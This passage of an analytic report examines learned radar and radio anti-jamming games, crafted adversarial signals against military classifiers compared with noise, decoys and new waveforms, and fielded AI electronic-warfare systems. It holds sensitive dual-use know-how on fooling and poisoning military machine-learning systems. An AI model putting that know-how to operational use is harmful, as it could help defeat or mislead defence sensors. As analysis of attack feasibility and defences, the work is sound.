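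Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the options directly, so they can represent the even mix. But according to Rudolph and colleagues, the basic forms of these methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play instead of settling on that mix.

A chase can still produce the equilibrium on average. If the radar spends a third of its time on each frequency, its average strategy is the even mix, even though an opponent who follows the chase could hit every pulse. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach equilibrium whenever both sides have low regret, and the proof is short. Suppose the radar's average score is J, and the average regrets per round are ε₁ for the radar and ε₂ for the jammer. By the definition of regret, no single choice could have earned the radar more than J + ε₁ against the jammer's average strategy. Nor could any single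 choice by the jammer have held the radar's average strategy below J − ε₂. Rudolph and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of strategies as half the gap between these two best responses, so it is at most

(ε₁ + ε₂) / 2

and it shrinks to zero as the regrets do.

This result applies only to the average strategy over the whole history, so it gives no guarantee for a radar that uses its most recent network. Counterfactual regret minimisation has the same limitation, so its deep version trains a separate network to reproduce the average strategy.

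Policy-gradient methods may be a simpler solution. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs on five games: liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Policy-gradient methods that reward randomness and limit the size of each update matched or beat the specialised game-solving algorithms. The researchers suggest that radar anti-jamming might benefit, but they tested no radar game, and their counterfactual-regret algorithm was not the one Li, Han and colleagues used. Still, deep Q-learning's trouble in the radar game is weak evidence against ordinary reinforcement learning in general, because the radar study did not try a policy-gradient method.

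When play does cycle, the side that adapts faster gains. Erpek and colleagues' transmitter needs ten rounds of 500 slots to find its best level of deception, and they assume that the jammer's type doesn't change in the meantime. If the jammer in the 2×2 game switches promptly and the transmitter lags, play is mostly in the cells worth 0.050 and 0.120, which average 0.085 if the two phases last equally long. If the transmitter is quicker, play alternates between the cells worth 0.216 and 0.140, which average 0.178. The slower side can avoid its disadvantage by randomising at the equilibrium rates instead of reacting. The expected payoff is then 0.130 whatever the other side does, provided that the opponent can't see each choice before the period ends.

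### What low regret leaves out

Low regret is a weaker guarantee than it seems when the jammer reacts to the radar. Suppose the jammer always uses the frequency of the radar's previous pulse. A radar choosing at random among frequencies A, B and C loses a third of its pulses. The jammer's choices are a delayed copy of the radar's, so they cover the three frequencies about equally. Against that same sequence of choices, any single frequency would also have lost about a third of the pulses, so the radar's regret is close to zero. Yet the radar would have lost no pulses if it had changed frequency after each one.

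Regret does not capture this because it scores a different choice against the jammer's past choices, even though a different choice would have changed what the jammer did next. For example, a radar that had stayed on A would have lost almost every pulse, but the regret calculation counts only a third as lost.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, tested learning radars against a jammer of this reactive kind. The jammer picks each frequency with a probability proportional to how often the radar used it in its last ten pulses. The researchers call the jammer adaptive, but its rule never changes. The radar again has 27 options per pulse and the jammer has three.

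Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each unknown payoff, draws a value from each, and acts as if those values were true. Li and colleagues combined it with regret matching, which the counterfactual method also uses to turn regrets into probabilities, and proved that an opponent can exploit the combination indefinitely.

In radar terms, their example has two frequencies. A pulse scores 1 if the jammer misses it and 1 − Δ if the jammer hits it, and the jammer knows the radar's current strategy and chooses its best response. The radar may stay on the jammed frequency for the whole game, and the chance of this is the same however long the game lasts. This can happen when its initial estimate of the clear frequency's payoff is too low, because it then never uses that frequency and never corrects the estimate. With Δ at 0.3, it loses 0.3 on every pulse, while an even mix would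 lose 0.15 on average. The optimistic version draws several values for each payoff and keeps the highest, so an untested option eventually looks good enough to try.

Against the reactive jammer, the optimistic version with regret matching reached an average regret of 0.01 with 0.1% as many samples as a baseline that also used regret matching. Most of that saving comes from better information. The baseline learns only from the score of the option it chose. The optimistic version also observes the jammer's frequency and knows the formula that links the two sides' choices to the score, so it learns about many options from each pulse. It needed 25% as many samples as another method that had the same information.

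Li and colleagues had learners play each other, but in games with random payoffs. Over ten million rounds, the methods that used the opponent's actions reduced regret faster than the baselines, both in self-play and against an opponent that knew the payoffs and the learner's current strategy. Their advantage shrank as the number of options grew. In these unstructured games, average regret after a given number of rounds rises in proportion to the number of options per side for these methods, but only with its square root for the baseline. A radar with many frequencies would therefore depend on knowing the structure of the payoffs.

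### Learning the jammer's rule

A radar can do better than low regret if it works out how the jammer reacts. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, compared two ways of using what the radar observes. Their radar sends four sub-pulses per pulse, each on one of three frequencies, which gives it 81 options.

An algorithm called action modelling identifies the frequencies the jammer has just used and calculates what each of the 81 options would have scored against them. It then lowers each option's probability according to how badly it would have done. If the signal strengths are known exactly and each pulse's loss is between 0 and 1, the radar's total regret after N pulses is at most 2√(N ln 81), so its average regret per pulse is below 0.1 after about 1,760 pulses. The standard method, which does not use the jammer's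 action, has a bound √81 times as large and needs roughly 81 times as many pulses for the same guarantee.

The other algorithm, called opponent modelling, counts how the jammer responded after each recent sequence of pulses. It keeps a separate strategy for each sequence, so it can learn, for example, to leave A after using it twice.

Liu and colleagues simulated three jammers. A stationary jammer chooses at random among three patterns that use only A and B, so C is always free. A deterministic jammer builds its pattern from frequencies the radar used in its last two pulses. A random-response jammer picks one of the two frequencies the radar used most in those pulses, choosing the more common one 70% of the time. The table shows the average number of pulses, over 1,000 trials, that the radar needed to keep its signal at twice the combined power of noise and jamming (3 dB).

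| Method | Stationary jammer | Deterministic jammer | Random-response jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard low-regret method | 9,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Deep Q-learning | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Action modelling | 1,500 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Opponent modelling | 8 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

Both methods that failed against the reactive jammers had falling average regret. They did about as well as the best single option, but no single option works against a jammer that copies the radar's recent frequencies. A radar that rotated through A, B and C, one frequency per pulse, would never be jammed by the random-response jammer, because its next frequency would always be the one missing from its last two pulses.

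Opponent modelling was also far quicker than deep Q-learning. It took 2,200 pulses, or 2.2 seconds at the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses per second, while deep Q-learning took 1.2 million pulses, or 20 minutes.

Liu and colleagues back the result with a stronger guarantee, for what they call universal regret, which compares the radar with the best choice for each pulse instead of the best single choice for the whole engagement. The bound is the earlier one multiplied by the square root of the number of possible histories. Under the paper's definition of a history, two pulses by each side with at least 81 options per pulse give at least 81⁴, or about 43 million, histories. The bound is then uninformative until about 750 million pulses. Even if a history included only the radar's own two pulses, it would be uninformative until about 115,000 pulses. The guarantee therefore does not explain the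 fast learning in the simulation, which must come from the simplicity of the jammers' rules or from only a few histories recurring.

The guarantee also requires the jammer's rule to stay fixed, as it did in every test. A jammer could follow a simple rule for a few thousand pulses while the radar adapted to it, then jam the frequency the radar had learned to treat as safe. Erpek and colleagues' transmitter used the same kind of poisoning against a jammer. A radar could limit the damage by giving more weight to recent pulses, or by returning to an equilibrium mix when its predictions start to fail. The study tested neither the attack nor these precautions.

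### From frequency games to crafted signals

These games are small. The radars have 27 or 81 options per pulse, all built from three frequencies, and the jammers have three, five or, in the 2026 study, at least 81. A real radar can also vary its power, pulse length, timing and direction, and each of these multiplies the number of combinations. This favours methods that generalise between similar options over methods that track each one separately.

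The players also know more than they would in combat. In the 2022 game, both sides see each other's frequencies after every pulse. In the 2024 and 2026 studies, the radar knows how any pair of choices determines its score, apart from a few quantities it can estimate. Some game-based methods for radios assume that the radio can see the jammer's action at the start of each hop, which *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* calls generally impractical. A jammer has even less information, because it can hear the radar's next pulse but cannot measure the radar's probability of detecting the target.

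Zero-sum scoring is another simplification. A jammer may want to save power and avoid revealing its position, but the radar gains nothing directly when the jammer uses more power. When one side's losses are not the other's gains, the short proof above fails because it uses a single score J for both. Two learners with low regret may then settle into behaviour that isn't a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result against every opponent.

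The options also stay the same throughout each simulation, so the equilibrium protects only against strategies already in the table, not against one that an engineer adds later. Suppose the jammer in the 2×2 game acquired a training method that discards most of the false examples, and could hold throughput to 0.060 when the transmitter acts normally and 0.080 when it deceives. The transmitter's 48% mix, which used to guarantee 0.130, would then deliver about 0.070.

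A crafted perturbation would be such an addition, but none of these games includes one. To add one, an analyst would need to know how much throughput or detection each disguise preserves against each classifier, and attack success rates don't measure that.

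## Operational analysis of crafted signals against simpler countermeasures

A force that wants to mislead an enemy's classifier can send noise, set out decoys, stop transmitting or switch to a waveform the enemy has never recorded. None of these methods requires a surrogate model or a gradient. Most of the experiments described so far compared crafted signals with each other or with noise of equal power, but a commander can use stronger noise or another method.

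In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked how much crafted inputs threaten the US military's AI systems and whether cheaper methods would achieve the same effect. RAND, a US policy research organisation, published the report in December 2022, before most of the radar simulations and the live test on drone detectors.

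In their scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can examine only a small part of the data, so they review what neural networks flag. The enemy wants the networks to miss the asset. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind pose less risk than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver.

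The study left out decoys meant to cause false alarms, as well as attacks that break into a network and alter its data. It also left out electronic intelligence, which includes the analysis of radar signals, partly to keep the report unclassified. Its results therefore apply to learned jammers only by analogy.

### What the deceiving side needs to know

To measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort images into ten classes, such as cars and ships. The network correctly identified 73% of the clean images. They then attacked it repeatedly with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker less information each time.

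| What the deceiving side knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and its own training images are blurred | 20% |

The deceiving side did only about ten percentage points worse without knowledge of the target model, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that such attacks need a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images may be so uniform that the surrogate was very similar to the target. The deceiving side's substitute data also seem to have come from the same public collection as the target's data. An enemy's jammer would have learned from recordings made with its own receivers, and in the radar simulations attacks transferred much less well between some network designs, even with shared data.

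In the experiment, the deceiving side could also change every pixel digitally. The report doesn't give the size of the changes or the effect of random noise of the same size, so the 18% may be partly due to the network's fragility.

A deceiving side could fill the gaps in its knowledge by spying or hacking. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. But an intruder who gains access to the system may no longer need a crafted signal. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which cites the RAND report, ordinary hacking is then often a more practical way to attack the system's AI.

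A captured jammer is an exception. Its captors could obtain the model's internals without having access to the jammers still in service, and a crafted signal could then reach those jammers through their antennas.

The jammer's owner could respond by replacing the model. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this defence in which the owner splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part and keeps the spares. Under the attack with no inside knowledge, models trained on a third of the data scored 10% to 12%, against 18% for one trained on all of it. The spares are therefore worth having only if theft is likely.

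### Crafted sound against static

The study's closest comparison with radio deception used voice recordings. Zhang and colleagues altered Mandarin clips from 100 people in four ways and tested how well a network could identify the speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Crafted perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

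Two of the simple methods easily beat the crafted attack, but that attack was designed to make speech-to-text systems write down the wrong words. Zhang and colleagues found that it could succeed every time at that task, with about a minute of computing for each second of sound. It affected speaker identification only as a side effect, so the table doesn't show how a perturbation computed to disrupt speaker identification would have compared with static.

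The methods also differed in strength. The crafted change was imperceptible to a listener, while the report says only that the static needn't be very loud and gives no level for it. In the radio experiments, noise as strong as the perturbation had little effect on the classifier. Both findings can be right, because untargeted noise can still work if it is strong enough.

Flowers and colleagues measured an 8 dB advantage for crafted perturbations over noise, so noise would have to be about six times as strong to do similar damage. A jammer may be able to transmit that much power, but a radio hiding its own modulation usually can't, because the noise would also degrade its own link. The perturbation that Hameed and colleagues used lowers the effective SNR of a 20 dB link to about 11 dB, and noise six times as strong would lower it to about 3.5 dB.

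The lower sampling rate worked best. A reduction of just 10% badly degraded the network's performance, though people couldn't hear the difference. This method resembles a new waveform more than a perturbation, since it moves the signal away from the network's training data. It is also simple to counter by training the network on several rates or converting every recording to the lowest one.

Encryption would have been simpler still, but Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it would leave their listening system with nothing useful to analyse. That is a strong argument for encryption if a force wants to hide who is speaking and what they are saying. Encryption doesn't solve the problem of a learned jammer, though, because a classifier can still recognise an encrypted message's modulation scheme.

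### The value of looking normal

The crafted recordings had one clear advantage in that they were much harder to tell from untouched ones when Zhang and colleagues plotted all the clips by the features that varied most. The three simple methods formed separate groups, so a listener with a large store of ordinary recordings could spot them from the plot alone. Because the plot captured only about 35% of the variation, a purpose-built detector might still find the crafted clips.

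A less effective deception can do more harm in total if it lasts longer. Suppose the enemy analyses 100 clips a day. The lower sampling rate causes 50 extra errors a day and the crafted attack causes 12. If the enemy notices the lower sampling rate and retrains after three days, it will have made 150 extra errors. The crafted attack passes that total on the thirteenth day if the enemy still hasn't noticed it.

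That advantage is of little use if the perturbation doesn't survive transmission. When Zhang and colleagues played the crafted sound into a microphone and sent it by radio, recording and background noise ruined its effect. In a test with a software-defined radio, the clean recordings also arrived too noisy for the network to transcribe. This second test is weak evidence about crafted sound, but it suggests that an ordinary poor link can prevent transcription without any deception.

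The report mentions a stronger attack, FAKEBOB, which G. Chen and colleagues published in 2021. It queries a speaker-recognition model and needs no access to the model's internals. It succeeded 34% to 68% of the time when transferred to other models and 70% to 100% when played through the air. Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks might be approaching operational relevance, although the tests typically put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. An enemy jammer also wouldn't respond to the queries that FAKEBOB relies on.

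The later live test on drone detectors better addresses RAND's doubts about delivery, though it covered only a few metres and its designers knew which detector designs to expect.

Zhang and colleagues also had trouble reproducing some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

### Cameras and imaging radar

An attack can fail in the field even when the attacker knows the model completely. Zhang and colleagues printed patterns computed against three object-detection networks, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions had cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone climbed above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve them.

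They add that at 30 frames per second, an attack that worked on 99% of video frames would still reveal the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for a fixed pattern that stays in view. The problem of distance doesn't apply directly to radio either, because a perturbation sent from the same antenna as the signal weakens along with it.

Zhang and colleagues tested corner reflectors as a simple countermeasure to imaging radar. These metal shapes send a radar's pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. In simulation, putting one on each vehicle lowered a network's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100, while reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the network scored 56. A simple method can therefore fail as quickly as a crafted one, and the bright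 spots might also draw a human analyst's attention.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a jamming transmitter that records a radar's pulses and returns altered copies can put noise or false objects anywhere in the radar's image. Because this could fool people as well as the network, they see no operational sense in sending a perturbation that fools only the network. They didn't test such a transmitter, and they note that it would need to track the radar very accurately.

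The argument is convincing when the false objects are enough by themselves. It is weaker when the radar classifies the jamming and chooses a counter that would remove them, because a perturbation could then protect the false objects by causing the radar to choose the wrong counter.

### Checking one sensor against another

A pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor. Suppose three sensors are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote is then right 97% of the time. If a crafted input makes one sensor always wrong, the vote is right only when the other two are both right, which happens 81% of the time. The combination is much better than the fooled sensor alone, but its error rate rises from 3% to 19%.

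Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps following an object when its label changes. Against software like Uber's, a crafted signal might do harm just by making the label keep changing, even if it never produced the specific wrong label the attacker wanted.

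The case for fusion rests on this example and on reasoning, since Zhang and colleagues didn't attack a combined system. A jammer may also have fewer useful sensors to combine. A camera can't identify a radio's modulation, though a direction-finding receiver could show that a signal comes from an unexpected place.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

RAND called the risk from adversarial attacks lower than research implied, but DARPA draws a different conclusion from the shortage of field evidence. According to its *SABER* programme page, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risk to battlefield systems remains "largely unknown". DARPA's conclusion seems safer for jammers, which RAND didn't study.

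Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out a plan to measure the risk. A team would attack an autonomous ground vehicle and then a drone in realistic settings, using any mix of physical tricks, crafted inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. The plan scores the team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

Here P is the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale. The weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each factor matters. A higher R means a more effective attack.

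The choice of weights can decide the comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crafted signal has P = 0.2, T = 0.9 and C = 0.7, and noise has P = 0.5, T = 0.1 and C = 0.1. With equal weights, noise scores 4.3 and the crafted signal 1.7. If performance gets a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the crafted signal scores 3.1 and noise 2.4. Speed and cost usually favour noise, so a crafted signal has to do much more damage to be worth using.

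The programme won't settle the matter for jammers, because neither of its test systems is a jammer. It also counts only attacks that make the AI itself fail, which excludes conventional jamming of ordinary equipment.

Experts consulted for a NATO study expected enemies to use simpler methods than crafted signals. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, lists the four actions they considered most likely: blinding sensors, confusing algorithms with data that fit no pattern, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. None of these needs a computed perturbation, although spying could supply the knowledge to make one. The list records opinions from interviews and a workshop, so it is evidence of what specialists expect rather than of what works. Kunertova also notes that electronic warfare in general needs detailed knowledge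 of enemy waveforms, so simpler methods don't avoid that requirement.

Chinese military writing covers both crafted signals and simpler countermeasures. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine that lists crafted inputs alongside corrupted data, false signatures and floods of electromagnetic noise. In the exercise it recounts, however, the winning side used decoy guns, an option RAND left for future work, and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at these decoys and gave away its own positions. The exercise controllers ruled that it had lost more than half its firing units.

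A former leader of digital transformation at the CIA is more pessimistic, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI may be the most important AI battlefront* that adversarial operations against AI often move faster than US defences can adapt. Outsiders can't check a judgement based on classified work, but it is a reason not to treat the public record as complete.

### When no human checks

Human review in RAND's scenario offers less protection than it seems to, because people examine only what the networks flag. They may catch a decoy, but they never see a target that is successfully hidden. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such misses are hard to notice and recommend support teams that watch for patterns of failure.

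A jammer that responds automatically also removes the human check on decoys. Military decisions are getting faster. At an exercise in Morocco, a US officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a targeting decision that might once have taken two or three hours had taken three minutes. A human still approved that strike, though the officer said systems that can fire without human approval already exist. He was talking about weapons, and jamming leaves even less time for approval.

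Automation weakens RAND's argument that a deception should fool people as well as machines. But it helps simple methods as much as crafted signals, because a crude decoy that no human would believe may still fool an unsupervised jammer.

Learning may change the balance more. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) claims that cognitive systems, unlike threat libraries, can select a response to signals they have never seen. The author's company develops such systems, and the article includes no test results. If the claim is right, a new waveform will protect a radio for less time. This may give crafted signals little advantage, though, because a jammer that evaluates its methods by their effects can also recover after mislabelling a signal.

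### Choosing between them

The simple methods have different limits, and a crafted signal is most useful where the deceiving side can't accept those limits.

| Simple method | What the deceiving side must know | When it is enough | When a crafted signal could do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The enemy's frequencies | There is power to spare and no friendly signal to protect | The sender's message or false targets must stay readable |
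| Decoys | What the enemy looks for | The enemy can't examine or jam every contact | The enemy can pick out the real signal, which must stay on the air |
| Silence | When the enemy is listening | The message can wait, or another sensor can replace the radar | The link or radar must keep working |
| New waveform | What the enemy has recorded | The enemy relies on a threat library | Older equipment or a fixed standard rules out a change |

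Even in the last column, the crafted signal helps only if it changes what the enemy does. Suppose a force has captured a jammer that matches its waveform to the modulation it recognises. The force's older radios can't change modulation and have to keep transmitting, but a nearby helper can add a perturbation. If the perturbation survives the channel and the mismatched jamming is much weaker, the helper could keep the link open when silence, noise and a new waveform are unavailable. The perturbation would achieve nothing against a jammer that covers the whole band with noise.

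## Fielded systems and the speed at which each side adapts

A new waveform protects a radar or radio only until the enemy has recorded it and updated its own equipment. Most public evidence on how long that takes comes from American aircraft, and much of it from the companies that sell the equipment.

### A radar that the F-35 did not recognise

In early 2022, US Air Force F-35s patrolled NATO's eastern flank and collected emissions from air defences in Ukraine and Kaliningrad. The original account is Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023). In it, Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded one of the wings involved, describes looking at an SA-20, a version of the Russian-made S-300 missile system. He knew what it was, and intelligence reports placed one there, but his jet did not identify it. His explanation was that the system was operating, "potentially, in a war reserve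 mode that we haven't seen before".

If so, the signal had no entry in the jet's threat library, and the SA-20's operators needed only a mode they had kept off the air, not any knowledge of the F-35's software. Andrle said only "potentially", and the explanation remains uncertain because a faulty library entry for a known mode would have looked the same from the cockpit.

The jet flagged the object. Troops then updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft, after which NATO forces could identify and locate the system. The account doesn't include how long this took. If the system was using a war reserve mode, that mode worked as a surprise once and then lost much of its value.

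A neural network might not have done better. An ordinary classifier assigns every signal to one of the classes in its training data, so it may confidently misidentify an unfamiliar mode that a library would report as "unknown". That can be worse for the pilot, because nobody then has a reason to send the recording for analysis.

### Software that identifies signals

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that its Project Overwatch had flown a trained model on an F-35 from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The model resolved ambiguities among emitters and put its own identification on the pilot's display. On the ground, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight.

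A spokesperson confirmed to Breaking Defense that Lockheed Martin paid for the project itself (*Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, 2026), so no Air Force contract was involved. According to Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*, the company gave the jet's sensor-fusion system a confusing input. The demonstration shows that a model can run on the aircraft's computers and that engineers can change it between flights. The company claims that the model improved the pilot's awareness and shortened decisions, but it published no accuracy figures, no count of emitters and no test against an opponent trying to fool the model.

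The pilot saw both the old system's identification and the new one. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that the jet still relies on its built-in library, and that nobody outside the company knows how long the whole update took. "Within minutes" covers only the retraining. If, for example, the aircraft needs two hours to fly home, analysts need an hour to download and check the recordings, training takes ten minutes, and testing and loading take fifty, the whole update takes four hours. Instant training would shorten it by about 4%.

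Raytheon had flown a comparable device a year earlier. Its Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS) is a card that slots into a radar warning receiver, which alerts the pilot when a hostile radar is tracking the aircraft. More than 600 of these receivers are in use on older aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *New plug-and-play AI can protect pilots of non-stealth planes* (2025). Raytheon tested the card on its own aircraft and then on an Air National Guard F-16, running three algorithms from three suppliers.

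CADS analyses unfamiliar signals in flight but doesn't counter them. Michael Baladjanian, a Raytheon vice-president, said he was looking at electronic attack for later. His team integrated all three algorithms in a laboratory in less than a day. If an air force could swap them that quickly in service, an enemy training a surrogate model would have to guess which algorithm it faced.

Raytheon expected the Air Force to begin buying CADS in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Raytheon ready to add AI-enabled radar warning receiver to fighter jets* (2025), but the company's sales forecast doesn't show that the system was deployed. European firms are also applying AI to electronic warfare; Calibre Defence's *Raytheon demonstrates AI-enabled radar warning receiver* mentions a 2023 partnership between Helsing and Saab to do so.

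### Software that also acts

Two tests by the American company L3Harris went beyond identification. In April, L3Harris (2026) reported on a US Army experiment in which several drones carrying its Deceptor payload detected and located radio emitters, combined data from several sensors and jammed the emitters. L3Harris called the capability autonomous but did not state whether a person approved the jamming or whether a trained model chose the technique. It also gave no measure of the jamming's effect.

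In July, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI, whose Hivemind software flies drones without a pilot. The companies had run a simulated test in February, and L3Harris (2026) had promised a live one with real emitters. In the flight test, a drone sensed and characterised unknown threats and shared the data over a network. Hivemind then rerouted the following aircraft through a safe zone without human input. One of the drones, a Green Wolf, carried electronic attack equipment, but the only response L3Harris describes is the change of route.

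The April test therefore included jamming with an unstated degree of human control, and the July test included a response without human control but no reported jamming. L3Harris published no success rates for either test.

An opponent can also exploit rerouting. A decoy emitter could make a safe route look dangerous, or divert the aircraft towards a real missile battery that has its radar off.

In an interview summarised by JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Karen Zita Haigh, a specialist in cognitive electronic warfare, reserves the word "cognitive" for a system that learns from its own actions during the mission with minimal human supervision, not one that applies a static model. None of the published tests demonstrated this kind of learning.

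| System | How it handles signals | Response | Where it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 library, 2022 | Compares them with stored entries | The pilot decides | People update the data on the ground |
| Project Overwatch | A trained model names the emitter | The pilot decides | On the ground, between flights |
| CADS | Algorithms analyse unfamiliar signals | The pilot decides | Not stated |
| L3Harris, April test | Detects and locates emitters | Jamming, human approval not stated | Not stated |
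| L3Harris, July test | Characterises unknown threats | New route, no human input | Not stated |

Public accounts of the war in Ukraine contain little about learned models, although both sides jam heavily and the war should be the best source of evidence. JED mentions reports that Ukrainian forces had hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centres, which would mean that a force in combat has turned its enemy's jamming against it. The summary doesn't explain the method or mention a trained model on either side. The F-35 patrols at the edge of the war are better documented, but the software that failed there was a stored library rather than a learned model.

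### How long each step takes

The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing collects recordings of new signals, analyses them and sends updates back to aircraft. Its commander at the time, Colonel Josh Koslov, set a goal of doing this in three hours, which he once called a "moonshot". *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) reported his claim that more than half of the wing's 70 systems already met this goal. In February 2026, Breaking Defense reported that updates take hours for a growing number of systems but can still take months for older aircraft.

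The table lists these times alongside the much shorter ones from Erpek and colleagues' jamming simulation and the much longer one from RAND.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One decision by a trained jammer | 0.024 milliseconds | Simulation by Erpek and colleagues |
| Gathering data for a new jammer model | 33 to 500 seconds | The same simulation |
| Retraining the Overwatch model | Minutes | Claim by Lockheed Martin, excluding collection and loading |
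| US Air Force electronic-warfare update | Goal of three hours | Over half of 70 systems in June 2024 (Losey), still months for some older aircraft in 2026 (Breaking Defense) |
| New tactics and training | Weeks | RAND's account |

A jammer that makes a decision every 0.024 milliseconds could make 450 million decisions during a three-hour update. But it adapts only when its model changes, and until then it gives the same wrong answer to the same signal every time.

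How long the jammer takes to gather data depends on the simulated link. It collected one example per second, and the 33-second version relied mostly on generated examples. On a link with a thousand time slots per second, it could collect 500 real examples in half a second, and generating more would only slow it down. The number of examples a jammer needs is therefore a better guide to how long it would take on another link than the number of seconds it took in the simulation.

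Koslov told the same event that, to meet the three-hour goal, his wing would also need enough resources to process wartime volumes of data and send the results back to the field. Recordings go to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida or to another reprogramming centre. An enemy that jams or cuts the links to those centres makes updates take longer without improving its own equipment, and forces scattered across the Pacific would depend heavily on such links.

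Preparing signals in advance also helps. Suppose a force has ten radar modes that its enemy has never recorded, and uses each until the enemy's update arrives. The stock lasts 30 hours if updates take three hours, and two and a half years if they take three months. The same would be true of ten stored perturbations if each update defeated only one of them. But retraining on one crafted pattern might weaken several others, so the stock could run out sooner.

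### Models that stay frozen during a mission

A frozen model keeps the same learned values until someone replaces it. If a disguise fools the model ten minutes into a six-hour flight, the disguise can keep working for the rest of the flight. An update that takes three hours helps aircraft that take off afterwards, but it helps those already in the air only if they can receive new software in flight.

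All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the problem. The F-35 over Eastern Europe marked the SA-20 as unidentified, so the repair could begin. If the system confidently labels a crafted signal "civilian weather radar", it gives no such warning, and the error continues until another sensor, an intelligence report or a failed mission exposes it. The pilot might notice the error on Overwatch's display, which lets them see when the old and new identifications disagree. But the pilot then has to judge which is right, and Lockheed Martin itself argues that operators have no time to synthesise data at such moments.

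Freezing the model lets testers examine the exact version that will fly, and it prevents an enemy's signals from altering the model during the mission. A frozen model also repeats its errors, which leaves a pattern in the recordings that analysts can find.

The enemy could poison the new model through these recordings, though, because an automated labelling tool could mislabel some of the enemy's signals. Analysts can guard against this by comparing the labels with other intelligence before aircraft fly with the new model, but a three-hour goal makes it harder to find time for that check.

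### Models that learn during a mission

A jammer that retrains in the field can learn to see through a disguise that is used repeatedly. If it retrained every 500 seconds, it would do so 21 times before a three-hour update arrived. But each retraining also gives its opponent another chance to poison the model, as a transmitter did in a simulation by Erpek and colleagues.

A designer could combine the two approaches by keeping a tested, frozen model as a fallback and returning to it when the learning model performs worse. This limits the damage poisoning can do, as long as the system can detect the drop in performance relative to the frozen model.

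Haigh recommended diverse training data as the most effective protection against manipulation, though she accepted that nothing is foolproof. She also suggested homomorphic encryption, which keeps the input and every intermediate result encrypted. This would make it harder for a spy or captor to read what the system is computing, but it wouldn't stop a deceptive radio signal, which arrives through the antenna before encryption.

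### Fast learning from bad feedback

Haigh wants a system that notices when an action has failed and tries something else. She said it is critical to monitor continuously whether the intended effects are occurring, and that military operations have historically lagged in this. Such monitoring is harder for a jammer because the target controls much of what the jammer can observe.

Suppose, for example, that a jammer has two techniques, A, which works 80% of the time, and B, which works 40% of the time. After each attempt it judges from the target's behaviour whether the jamming worked, and it is right with probability c. Technique A then appears to work with frequency 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c), and B with frequency 0.4c + 0.6(1 − c). The gap between them is 0.4(2c − 1), which reaches zero when c falls to one half. The last column gives the number of attempts needed to tell A from B with the same statistical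 confidence, relative to the number needed with perfect feedback.

| Judgements that are right | A appears to work | B appears to work | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 40% | 1 |
| 75% | 65% | 45% | About 5 times as many |
| 60% | 56% | 48% | About 31 times as many |
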